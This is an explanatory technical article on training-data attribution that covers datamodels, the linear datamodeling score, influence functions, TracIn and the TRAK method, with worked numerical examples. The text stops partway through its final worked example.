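# Training-data attribution with TRAK and projected gradients: how it works and how it is used to debug models

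## What does it mean for training data to drive an output?

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a chosen output of a trained model. Engineers use them to find the mislabelled examples behind an error, to choose training data, and to trace a language model's statement back to the training documents it came from. A method takes a model, its training set and one output, and returns an attribution score for every training example. The size of the score shows how strongly the example influenced the output, and the sign shows whether it raised the output (positive) or lowered it (negative) (Deng, Hu et al., 2025, *A Survey of Data Attribution*).

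*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel. It needs only a handful of trained models, while the most accurate earlier methods needed thousands. Understanding it requires a few terms from neural network training and a definition of "contributed" that can be tested by experiment.

### Parameters, loss and the output to explain

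A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and θ stands for all of them together. GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by current standards, has 124 million parameters. The loss L(z; θ) measures how badly the network does on an example z when its parameters are θ. Training searches for the parameters that make the total loss over the training set S as small as possible, and θ(S) denotes the parameters it finds.

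The gradient and the Hessian describe the loss near a given θ. The gradient lists one slope per parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases with the others held fixed. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. It contains the rate at which each slope changes as each parameter increases, and so describes the curvature of the loss. For GPT-2 small, the gradient has 124 million entries and the Hessian has about 15 million billion, which would take some 60 petabytes to store at four bytes per entry.

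The gradient and the Hessian are easy to compute for a model with one parameter. Suppose the model predicts the same number θ for every input, its training examples are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is the squared error. The total loss is (θ − 1)² + (θ − 2)² + (θ − 6)². Its gradient is 6θ − 18 and its Hessian is 6. The gradient is zero at θ = 3, the average of the examples, so training ends there. The three examples' individual gradients at that point are 4, 2 and −6, which sum to zero.

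The user also has to choose which number to explain. The model output function f(z; θ) computes that number from an example z and the model's parameters θ. It can be the loss on a test example or, for a classifier, a logit, which is the raw score the network gives a class before converting scores into probabilities. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. It uses this difference instead of recording whether the prediction was right, because a right-or-wrong record discards the model's confidence and because least-squares regression suits continuous quantities better than binary ones. Another common choice is the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that class. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-odds rise from 2.2 to 4.6, so this measure still reflects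 changes in a prediction that is already confident.

The choice affects how to read the signs. If f is the loss, a positive score marks an example that made the prediction worse.

### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct meaning of "contributed" is a comparison between two trained models. The leave-one-out effect of training example zᵢ on the output for z is

f(z; θ(S)) − f(z; θ(S without zᵢ)),

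the output after training on everything minus the output after training on everything except zᵢ. In the one-parameter model, take the prediction itself as the output. Without the 6 the average falls from 3 to 1.5, so that example has an effect of +1.5. Without the 1 it rises to 4, so that example has an effect of −1.

Measuring this for every example requires retraining the model once per example. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Ilyas and colleagues could train a small network on half of them in 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. Even at that speed, 50,000 retrainings would take nearly ten days.

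One retraining per image is not enough. Training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines the target as the leave-one-out effect averaged over that randomness. Ilyas and colleagues averaged 100 models when they wanted a good estimate of an expected output. At 100 runs per deleted image, the ten days become more than two and a half years. For large language models, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls direct verification by retraining computationally prohibitive.

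### Resemblance, shared content and cause

Asking where a model's output came from can mean asking which training examples resemble it, which contain the same content, or which caused it.

Measuring how closely training documents resemble a text takes little compute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a retrieval step that ranks training documents by how close they are to the current text in the model's internal representation. The paper calls this similarity, not causation, and makes no claim about the results of retraining.

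Shared content can be found by comparing texts. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that searches the full training data of the OLMo language models, several trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), for passages that match a response word for word. The search takes 4.5 seconds per response on average. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this kind of link corroborative, and also count paraphrases and passages that logically imply the statement. If a model answers that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer, regardless of which model gave it or whether that model trained on the page.

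Training-data attribution is about which training data caused an output, which Worledge and colleagues call contributive attribution. A source contributed if a model trained without it would give a different output. They point out that the outputs can be compared by loss or by meaning. Suppose a model answers "3,475 kilometers", but would answer "3,475,000 meters" if a certain document were removed from its training data. The loss on the original answer may well change, but the claim is the same, so by meaning the document did not contribute. If the answer changed to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim would be different, so the document did contribute. Existing methods use the loss or a similar number, which is one reason they can give high scores to documents with no visible connection to the subject.

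Yu and colleagues designed a benchmark to separate resemblance from cause. They trained a language model further on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns one fixed value, so that only the documents they supplied could have taught the answer. They then mixed in an equal number of distractors, which are documents in the same format as the test question but about an irrelevant function. A distractor looks more like the question than the teaching documents do, but contains nothing that would supply the answer.

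For images, influence and visual similarity overlap a good deal. Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the largest measured influence on a test image usually look like it, and that positive influence comes mostly from images of the same class and negative influence mostly from other classes. Park and colleagues warn against judging an attribution method by how similar the images look, because visual similarity does not fully capture how one image affects a model's behaviour on another.

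Leave-one-out effects can miss a cause that many training examples share. If fifty documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them probably leaves the answer intact, so each leave-one-out effect is close to zero, even though deleting all fifty would remove the answer. Detecting this kind of influence requires varying many examples at once.

### Datamodels and the additivity assumption

Ilyas and colleagues did this with what they call datamodels. The procedure for one output is as follows:

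1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, for instance half of it.
2. Train a fresh model on each subset and record its output on the example of interest.
3. Describe each subset by a list of ones and zeros, one entry per training example, with a one for each example that the subset contains.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded output from this list. The regression weight of a training example is its attribution score.

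The regression finds the weights w that minimise the average of (w · 1ⱼ − fⱼ)² over the subsets, plus a penalty λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Here 1ⱼ is the list of ones and zeros for subset j, fⱼ is the output of the model trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which fits the expectation that any one prediction depends on few training examples. Without the penalty, a regression fitted to 300,000 trained models gave less accurate predictions than one fitted to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

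For CIFAR-10, each of the 300,000 models was trained on a random half of the images, so any given image was present for about 150,000 models and absent for the rest. Every training run therefore provided information about every weight, and the same models could be used for all the test images. On new random subsets, the linear formula's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs from actual training, even though its only input was which images were in the subset.

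A datamodel weight measures an example's average effect across many networks, each trained with a random half of the other examples, whereas a leave-one-out effect measures the change from removing the example from the full training set. Datamodels also require a lot of computation. Eight A100 processors trained about 40,000 networks a day, so training the whole pool takes over a week, even for a small network on small images. Park and colleagues therefore treat datamodels as an "oracle" of sorts, accurate but often too computationally demanding to use.

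A linear datamodel assumes additivity, so it predicts the effect of removing a group of training examples by summing their weights. Park and colleagues observe that most other attribution methods make the same assumption. Some adopt it as an axiom, and influence functions get it from a first-order approximation.

Additivity fails in the one-parameter model. Removing the 1 has an effect of −1 and removing the 2 has an effect of −0.5, so additivity predicts −1.5 for removing both. But removing both leaves only the 6, so the output rises from 3 to 6 and the true effect is −3. The prediction has the right sign but half the true size. This is an extreme case because there are only three training examples. Ilyas and colleagues found much better agreement in real networks. When they removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98.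 They did not expect a linear formula to hold for every possible subset.

### The linear datamodeling score

Additivity gives a way to test any attribution method, including those that never retrain anything. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, for this purpose. Let τᵢ be the attribution score of training example i for the output on z. The predicted output for a subset S′ is the sum of the scores of the examples in it:

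g(z, S′) = sum of τᵢ over all i in S′.

The evaluator draws m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of equal size, trains a model on each, and compares the two lists:

LDS(τ, z) = ρ( [f(z; θ(S₁)), …, f(z; θ(Sₘ))], [g(z, S₁), …, g(z, Sₘ)] ).

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(m(m² − 1)), where D is the sum of squared rank differences. A method's LDS on a test set is the average of its LDS over the examples.

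In an invented case, four training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2. Retraining the model on each of four subsets of two examples gives the actual outputs.

| Subset | Predicted output | Actual output | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B, D | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
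| C, D | −0.3 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so the LDS is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. The predictions miss the actual values by 0.4 to 0.6, but this doesn't lower the LDS, which depends only on the order. Four subsets are far too few for a real test, because a random ordering would score 0.8 or more one time in six. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 trained models are needed in practice.

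An LDS of 1 means that the scores put every set of retrained models in the right order. An LDS of 0 means that they give no information about the order, and a negative value means that they tend to reverse it. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that predicted and actual outputs approximately follow a joint normal distribution. Under that assumption, an LDS of 0.3 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.31, so the scores account for roughly a tenth of the variation in output between subsets. Given two random subsets, the one with the higher predicted output also has the higher actual output about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

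Some of the shortfall from 1 may come from noise in the test. If the evaluator trains R models per subset and averages their outputs, the remaining training randomness divides the ordinary correlation by √(1 + v/R), where v is the ratio of the variance due to training randomness to the variance due to the choice of subset. Vary and colleagues measured a median v of 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task. With the usual five runs per subset, even perfect scores would reach an LDS of only about 0.75 on CIFAR-10, but 0.98 on the BERT task. A measured LDS of 0.3 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 0.39 without the noise.

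The LDS also depends on the scores of all training examples. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that a single badly exaggerated score can distort the sums, and therefore the LDS. The LDS also tests only additive predictions, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) stresses, so even the best possible scores can have a low LDS when an output depends on particular combinations of examples.

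## How do influence functions estimate the effect without retraining?

An influence function estimates leave-one-out effects from a single trained model. It calculates how fast the trained parameters would change if one training example had slightly less weight, then extrapolates at that rate to zero weight.

The method comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual data points can distort an estimate. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, credit it to Hampel (1974) and Cook (1979). Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. They point out that earlier statistical work mostly used tiny datasets, and cite a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg with 24 examples and 10 parameters.

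### Adding weight to one example

Give training example zᵢ an extra weight ε in the total loss:

L(z₁; θ) + … + L(zₙ; θ) + ε L(zᵢ; θ).

Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training, and ε = −1 removes the example. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise this sum. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ; θ(ε)) = 0,

where R is the ordinary total loss and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

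H · dθ/dε + ∇L(zᵢ; θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ; θ).

H is the Hessian of the total loss and H⁻¹ is its inverse, which for a model with one parameter is simply 1/H. By the chain rule, the output f(z; θ) changes at the rate ∇f(z; θ)ᵀ dθ/dε, where the ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Removing the example changes ε by −1, and the leave-one-out effect subtracts the output without the example, so the two minus signs cancel. The attribution score is

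τᵢ = −∇f(z; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ; θ).

The scaling and sign of the formula vary between papers. Koh and Liang average the loss over the n examples, so their version has a factor of 1/n, and Park and colleagues write the product without the minus sign. The sign of any implementation is worth checking on an example whose effect is obvious.

In the one-parameter model trained on 1, 2 and 6, the Hessian is 6 and the gradient of the loss on the 6 is −6. The output is θ itself, so ∇f = 1. The score of the 6 is therefore −1 × (1/6) × (−6) = 1. This estimate has the right sign and is two thirds of the true effect, 1.5.

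The shortfall comes from assuming a constant rate. The exact answer here is θ(ε) = (9 + 6ε)/(3 + ε). Its slope is 1 at ε = 0 and increases as the 6 loses weight, reaching 2.25 at ε = −1.

Koh and Liang tested what each part of the formula contributes, using a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. The training example's gradient gives more influence to examples with a high loss, and leaving it out exaggerated the influence of many images that the model already fitted well. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much a change in the parameters would affect the losses on the other training examples. If it would hardly affect them, removing the example has a large effect. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7 and every 1 appeared to harm it, although many of the training 7s were actually harmful.

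Koh and Liang also showed how the scores can expose a fault in a dataset. They trained a logistic regression on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital. Beforehand, they deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The fault was hard to see in the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a child. But when they computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four training children each scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patient.

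### Correcting for leverage

The influence formula uses the curvature of the full training loss, including the curvature from the example being removed. In the one-parameter model, each example contributes 2 to the total curvature of 6, so removing the example with value 6 leaves a curvature of 4. At θ = 3, the gradient of the remaining loss is 4 + 2 = 6. Newton's method, a standard way to find a minimum, changes the parameter by minus the gradient divided by the curvature. The change is −6/4 = −1.5, which moves θ from 3 to the new average of 1.5. One step reaches the minimum exactly because the loss is quadratic.

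You can get the same answer faster by dividing the influence estimate by one minus the example's leverage, which is its share of the curvature. Here the leverage is 2/6 = 1/3, so the result is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. The same correction works for the other two examples, turning −2/3 into −1 for the example with value 1 and −1/3 into −0.5 for the example with value 2.

Pregibon derived the equivalent formula for logistic regression in 1981. Logistic regression computes a logit θ · x from an input x and converts it into a probability. To keep the signs simple, multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, so that θ · xᵢ is the logit of the correct class. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the correct class of training example i. Park and colleagues state the formula, called the one-step Newton approximation, as

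τᵢ = xᵀ (XᵀRX)⁻¹ xᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ), with hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀ (XᵀRX)⁻¹ xᵢ.

X is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and R is the diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). XᵀRX is the Hessian of the total loss, and hᵢ is the leverage. Without its denominator, the formula is the influence function for the logit. TRAK applies the same formula to neural networks after approximating each one as a logistic regression.

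The size of the correction depends on the number of examples per parameter. In an unregularised regression whose inputs are not redundant, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With Cook and Weisberg's 24 examples and 10 parameters, the average leverage would be 0.42, so the plain estimate would often be far too small. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, it would be 0.001, and the correction would hardly matter.

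*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) extends the correction to groups by summing the individual examples' Newton estimates. This helps, but the sum still leaves out interactions between examples. When both the 1 and the 2 are removed from the small model's training data, the plain influence estimates add up to −1 and the corrected ones to −1.5, which is half the true effect.

The factor 1 − pᵢ gives tiny scores to examples that the model fits well. If the model classifies an example correctly with a probability of 0.999, the factor is only 0.001. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) argues that such a score is correct for the effect of changing the example's weight but misleading for the effect of changing its label. Changing the label of a confidently fitted example could change the model a good deal, yet the influence function would predict almost no change.

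### The inverse Hessian

According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for a network with p parameters and n training examples. For GPT-2 small, the p³ term alone is about 2 × 10²⁴.

Influence functions avoid computing H⁻¹ itself by computing only its product with one gradient, s = H⁻¹∇f(z; θ). Scoring each training example then requires only that example's gradient and its dot product with s. Iterative solvers can find s by solving Hs = ∇f(z; θ) using only products of H with a vector. Computing such a product for one example takes about as long as computing its gradient and doesn't require constructing the full matrix.

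Conjugate gradients is the classic solver of this kind, but each iteration goes through the whole training set. LiSSA, an algorithm from *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016), uses a random example at each iteration instead. Koh and Liang adapted it as follows:

1. Scale the loss down so that no curvature exceeds 1.
2. Start with s₀ = v, where v is the gradient of the output.
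3. Draw a training example, compute the Hessian Hⱼ of its loss, and set sⱼ = v + (I − Hⱼ)sⱼ₋₁, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Repeat until s settles, then average several runs to reduce the noise.

In the one-parameter model, dividing the total loss by 10 gives a curvature of 0.6, so each iteration sets s to 1 + 0.4s. The values of s are 1, 1.4, 1.56 and 1.624, and they approach 1/0.6. Undoing the scaling gives influence estimates for the 6 of 0.6, 0.84, 0.936 and 0.974, which approach 1. For a logistic regression on 55,000 digit images, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten runs of 5,000 iterations, a total of 50,000 steps, which is fewer than the number of images.

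Negative curvature is a more fundamental problem than the Hessian's size. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. A neural network's loss often curves downwards in some directions, especially when training stops early, and may be flat in others. If the loss is flat in any direction, the Hessian has no inverse. If it curves downwards in a direction, the formula reverses the sign of the effect in that direction. LiSSA's values also grow without limit, because I − Hⱼ multiplies the component of s in that direction by more than 1 at each iteration.

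Koh and Liang's remedy is damping, which adds a positive number λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. A large enough λ makes all the curvatures positive. But damping also biases the estimates towards smaller effects. In the one-parameter model, adding λ = 2 lowers the estimate for the 6 from 6/6 = 1 to 6/8 = 0.75.

Later work usually also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton approximation, which for the total loss is

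G = sum over i of Jᵢᵀ Cᵢ Jᵢ.

Jᵢ contains the slopes of the network's outputs on example i with respect to its parameters, and Cᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The approximation drops the full Hessian's other term, which comes from the curvature of the outputs themselves. For the usual losses Cᵢ is never negative, so G isn't either. Suppose a model outputs θ², the target is 4 and the loss is (θ² − 4)². At θ = 1 the true second derivative is −4. The output's slope there is 2 and the loss has a curvature of 2 with respect to the output, so G = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. At θ = 2, where the model fits the target exactly, the true second derivative and G are both 32. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, G + λI, for language models.

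### TracIn and the sum over checkpoints

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, which needs no Hessian. It credits each training example with the changes in a test example's loss that occurred when the model trained on that training example. In the idealised version, training uses one example at a time, and the credits add up exactly to the total fall in the test example's loss.

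Suppose the one-parameter model starts at θ = 0 and takes a gradient step of size 0.1 on each of 1, 2 and 6 in turn, and the test example is 5. The steps take θ to 0.2, 0.56 and 1.65, and the test loss falls from 25 to 23.04, 19.71 and 11.24. The credits are these drops in loss, which are 1.96, 3.33 and 8.48. A positive credit means the example lowered the loss, which is the opposite of the sign convention for leave-one-out effects on a loss.

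TracIn's credit for an example can differ greatly from its leave-one-out effect, as the 1 shows. Early in training, a step towards 1 is also a step towards 5, so TracIn gives the example positive credit. But the example harms the fully trained model, since training without it lowers the test loss from 4 to 1. On later passes θ is above 1, so the example moves θ away from 5 and gets negative credit.

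Recording every step of a long training run is impractical. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and approximate the change in loss by a product of gradients:

TracIn(zᵢ, z) = sum over checkpoints t of ηₜ ∇L(zᵢ; θₜ) · ∇L(z; θₜ).

Here ηₜ is the step size at checkpoint t. With one checkpoint, this is the influence formula for a loss with the opposite sign and a constant in place of the inverse Hessian. It therefore doesn't account for how strongly the loss resists parameter changes in different directions, an omission that made the scores misleading in Koh and Liang's test with 1s and 7s.

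Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by mislabelling 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranking each image by its influence on its own loss. A mislabelled image should rank high, because little else in the training set supports its label. The top 20 per cent of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50 per cent for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer, because the full Hessian required too much computation. This is good evidence that TracIn finds label errors, but Pruthi and colleagues didn't compare the scores with the results of retraining.

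Proponents of TracIn argue that leave-one-out effects miss the influence of training examples that have near copies, and that influence functions assume a convergence that real training rarely reaches. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the idealised version of TracIn is also unrealistic, because it requires plain gradient descent on single examples, while real training uses batches. The choice of checkpoints matters too, since gradients late in training are tiny and scores from the final model alone can be noisy.

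### Are influence functions fragile in deep networks?

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining. For logistic regression, the two matched closely. They also tested a small convolutional image classifier that had 2,616 parameters and hadn't converged. Its predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential training images.

Basu, Pope and Feizi tested whether this holds for larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They began with a network on the Iris flower dataset that was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered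 it. Because the Hessian was exact, a poor solver could not explain the lower correlations.

They then moved to standard image classifiers. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. They selected the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on each test image, then retrained the network without each of the 40 in turn. The table shows the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest network to one of the deepest.

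| Network | MNIST digits, highest loss | MNIST digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The decline with depth is clear, although each entry is based on only one test image. The effect of weight decay is less consistent than the Iris result suggests. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 had a higher correlation without it (0.69) than with it (0.42).

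On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. Basu and colleagues doubted their ground truth in this case, because two more passes of training with every image included changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of deleting a single image.

Bae and colleagues accept that influence functions often fail to predict retraining. They dispute the explanation, and trace the mismatch to five sources:

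- **Warm start.** Influence functions describe changes near the current parameters, while retraining from random parameters can end at a different minimum.
- **Proximity.** Damping penalises movement away from the current parameters, and retraining has no such penalty.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, further training changes the model even with no example removed.
- **Linearisation.** The formula extends a rate of change to full removal, as when it gives 1 in place of 1.5.
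- **Solver error.** LiSSA and similar methods only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" counts only linearisation and solver error as true errors. The other sources of mismatch with retraining arise because influence functions approximate a different quantity, which the paper calls the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF is the set of parameters obtained by raising the loss on the removed example while keeping the network's parameters and its predictions on the training set close to their current values.

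Suppose that training of the one-parameter model stopped early, at θ = 2.5. If training then continues without the 6, θ ends at 1.5, a change of −1. This change combines a rise of 0.5 from finishing the training with a fall of 1.5 from removing the 6. The PBRF excludes the effect of finishing the training by treating the current prediction of 2.5 as the target for every example. It then minimises 3(θ − 2.5)² − (θ − 6)², which without damping gives θ = 0.75, a change of −1.75. This fall is larger than 1.5 because the gradient of the 6 is larger at 2.5 than at 3.

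Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with both kinds of retraining and with the PBRF, deleting 20 random training examples for each network. These are the rank correlations for the change in test loss on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from the original random start | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
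| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 is compatible with no relationship, and every value in the first column falls in that range. The agreement with the PBRF is much stronger. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch across the tasks tested, which included a small language model.

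Basu and colleagues reported similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch or from the trained parameters, whereas Bae and colleagues found that the starting point made a large difference. Basu and colleagues' main experiments started from the trained parameters, so the warm-start gap can't explain their low correlations, though the other gaps might.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and they may well be right. But an engineer who wants to delete data and train a new model needs to know the effect of retraining, and agreement with the PBRF doesn't show that an influence estimate predicts that effect.

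*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reports that Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, attribute some of the fragility of influence functions to how they were evaluated, and that other researchers trace much of the leave-one-out error to randomness in training. *Better Hessians Matter* also found that more accurate Hessian approximations consistently gave better scores, so the curvature term is worth computing. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting how the training data affects the distribution of a model's outputs across training runs. They derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the steps of training, without assuming that the loss is convex.

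This gives the method a better theoretical basis, but the dispute isn't settled. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) finds no consensus on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks. *Under the Influence* (2026) still gives theoretical reasons to expect poor results in language models, because networks usually violate the assumptions and the effect of a single example is very sensitive to the randomness of retraining. In 2020, Basu and colleagues had suggested getting around that noise by measuring the effect of removing groups of examples, which is large enough to detect. The linear datamodeling score does this with random subsets.

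## How does TRAK work, step by step?

TRAK estimates leave-one-out effects in a neural network by replacing the network with a logistic regression that closely matches it near its final parameters. Pregibon's one-step Newton formula already works well for logistic regression, so most of the method consists of making this replacement. Park and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Approximate the model's output as a linear function of its parameters.
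2. Project each example's gradient from one number per parameter down to k numbers.
3. Score every training example with a simplified Newton formula.
4. Do this for several models trained on random subsets of the data, and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero.

### Linearising the output

Start with a classifier that has two classes and outputs a single logit, f(z; θ). Let θ* be its parameters at the end of training. Near θ*, the output is approximately

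f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*).

Once training has ended, everything on the right except θ is fixed. Writing gᵢ for the gradient ∇f(zᵢ; θ*) on training example i, the same expression becomes

f(zᵢ; θ) ≈ gᵢᵀθ + bᵢ, with bᵢ = f(zᵢ; θ*) − gᵢᵀθ*.

This is the logit of a logistic regression with an added constant bᵢ. Its input is the gradient gᵢ instead of the original image or text. The constants don't depend on θ, so the Newton formula still holds. They affect the scores only through the predicted probabilities, which TRAK takes from the network, so it doesn't need to compute bᵢ.

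The linear approximation is accurate only near the final parameters. Suppose a model outputs θ² and training ends at θ* = 2, where the output and its slope are both 4. The linear version is 4θ − 4. It gives 3.6 at θ = 1.9, where the true output is 3.61, but 0 at θ = 1, where the true output is 1. TRAK therefore assumes that removing training examples changes the network's gradients very little.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, showed that the error from this assumption can be as large as the effect being estimated. They also simulated a three-class problem with 200 parameters and measured each training example's effect on its own output (strong) and on an unrelated test point (weak). At the 95th percentile of each group, the linear model's effects were about 1.8 times the true ones. Strong effects were still mostly larger than weak ones.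 In the linear model, the 5th percentile of the strong group was 1.49 times the 95th percentile of the weak group, compared with 1.66 times for the true effects.

This suggests that TRAK can find the most influential examples even when it gets their exact order and effect sizes wrong. The main theorems cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most neural networks. However, Tong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in experiments on CIFAR-10.

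### The neural tangent kernel

A linear model of this kind is also a kernel method, meaning that it makes predictions from a measure of similarity between pairs of examples. Here the similarity is the dot product of the two examples' gradients,

K(z, z′) = ∇f(z; θ)ᵀ∇f(z′; θ).

This is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It describes how training on one example affects the output on another. If K(z, z′) is large and positive, a small training step that raises the output on z′ also raises the output on z. If K(z, z′) is zero, the step leaves the output on z unchanged to a first approximation.

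In theory, the gradients of an infinitely wide network stay constant during training, so the network behaves exactly like a linear model. The gradients of real networks change, so researchers also study the empirical neural tangent kernel, which they compute from an actual network's gradients. TRAK uses the kernel of the trained network, which is the "after kernel" in its full name.

Park and colleagues cite earlier evidence that regression with the empirical kernel approximates real networks well. They also cite work suggesting that a network's features change quickly early in training and then settle. TRAK models only the later stage, and Park and colleagues suggest that leaving out the early stage may explain part of TRAK's remaining error.

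"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" tests whether the full gradient is necessary by using only the features from the network's second-to-last layer. The linear datamodeling score fell from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2 (the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10), from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.589 to 0.195 for the language model BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task. This reduced version is almost the same as an influence function for the last layer, which scored 0.19 on QNLI. Much of what TRAK measures therefore comes from the earlier layers.

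### Projecting the gradients and computing the scores

The linear model still has as many parameters as the network. To shrink it, TRAK draws a random matrix P with one row per parameter and k columns, and computes the projected gradient

φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z; θ*).

The entries of P are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so dot products between projected gradients are approximately k times those between the full gradients. The factor of k cancels in the scoring formula.

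Projection also makes it possible to invert the matrix in that formula. The gradients of n training examples span at most n directions, so if the network has more than n parameters, the unprojected matrix has no inverse. The projected matrix normally has one when k is smaller than n. TRAK's *API reference* also lists an optional regularisation parameter, which is zero by default.

Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the projected gradients φ₁, …, φₙ of the training examples, and let pᵢ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class of example i. For a single model, the scores are

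τ(z, S) = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀQ,

where Q is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 − pᵢ. This formula gives all n scores at once. The score of training example i is

τᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

### A worked example

Suppose k = 2 and there are three training examples, A, B and C, with projected gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 to their correct classes, so their weights in Q are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The query, the test example to explain, has the projected gradient (1, 0).

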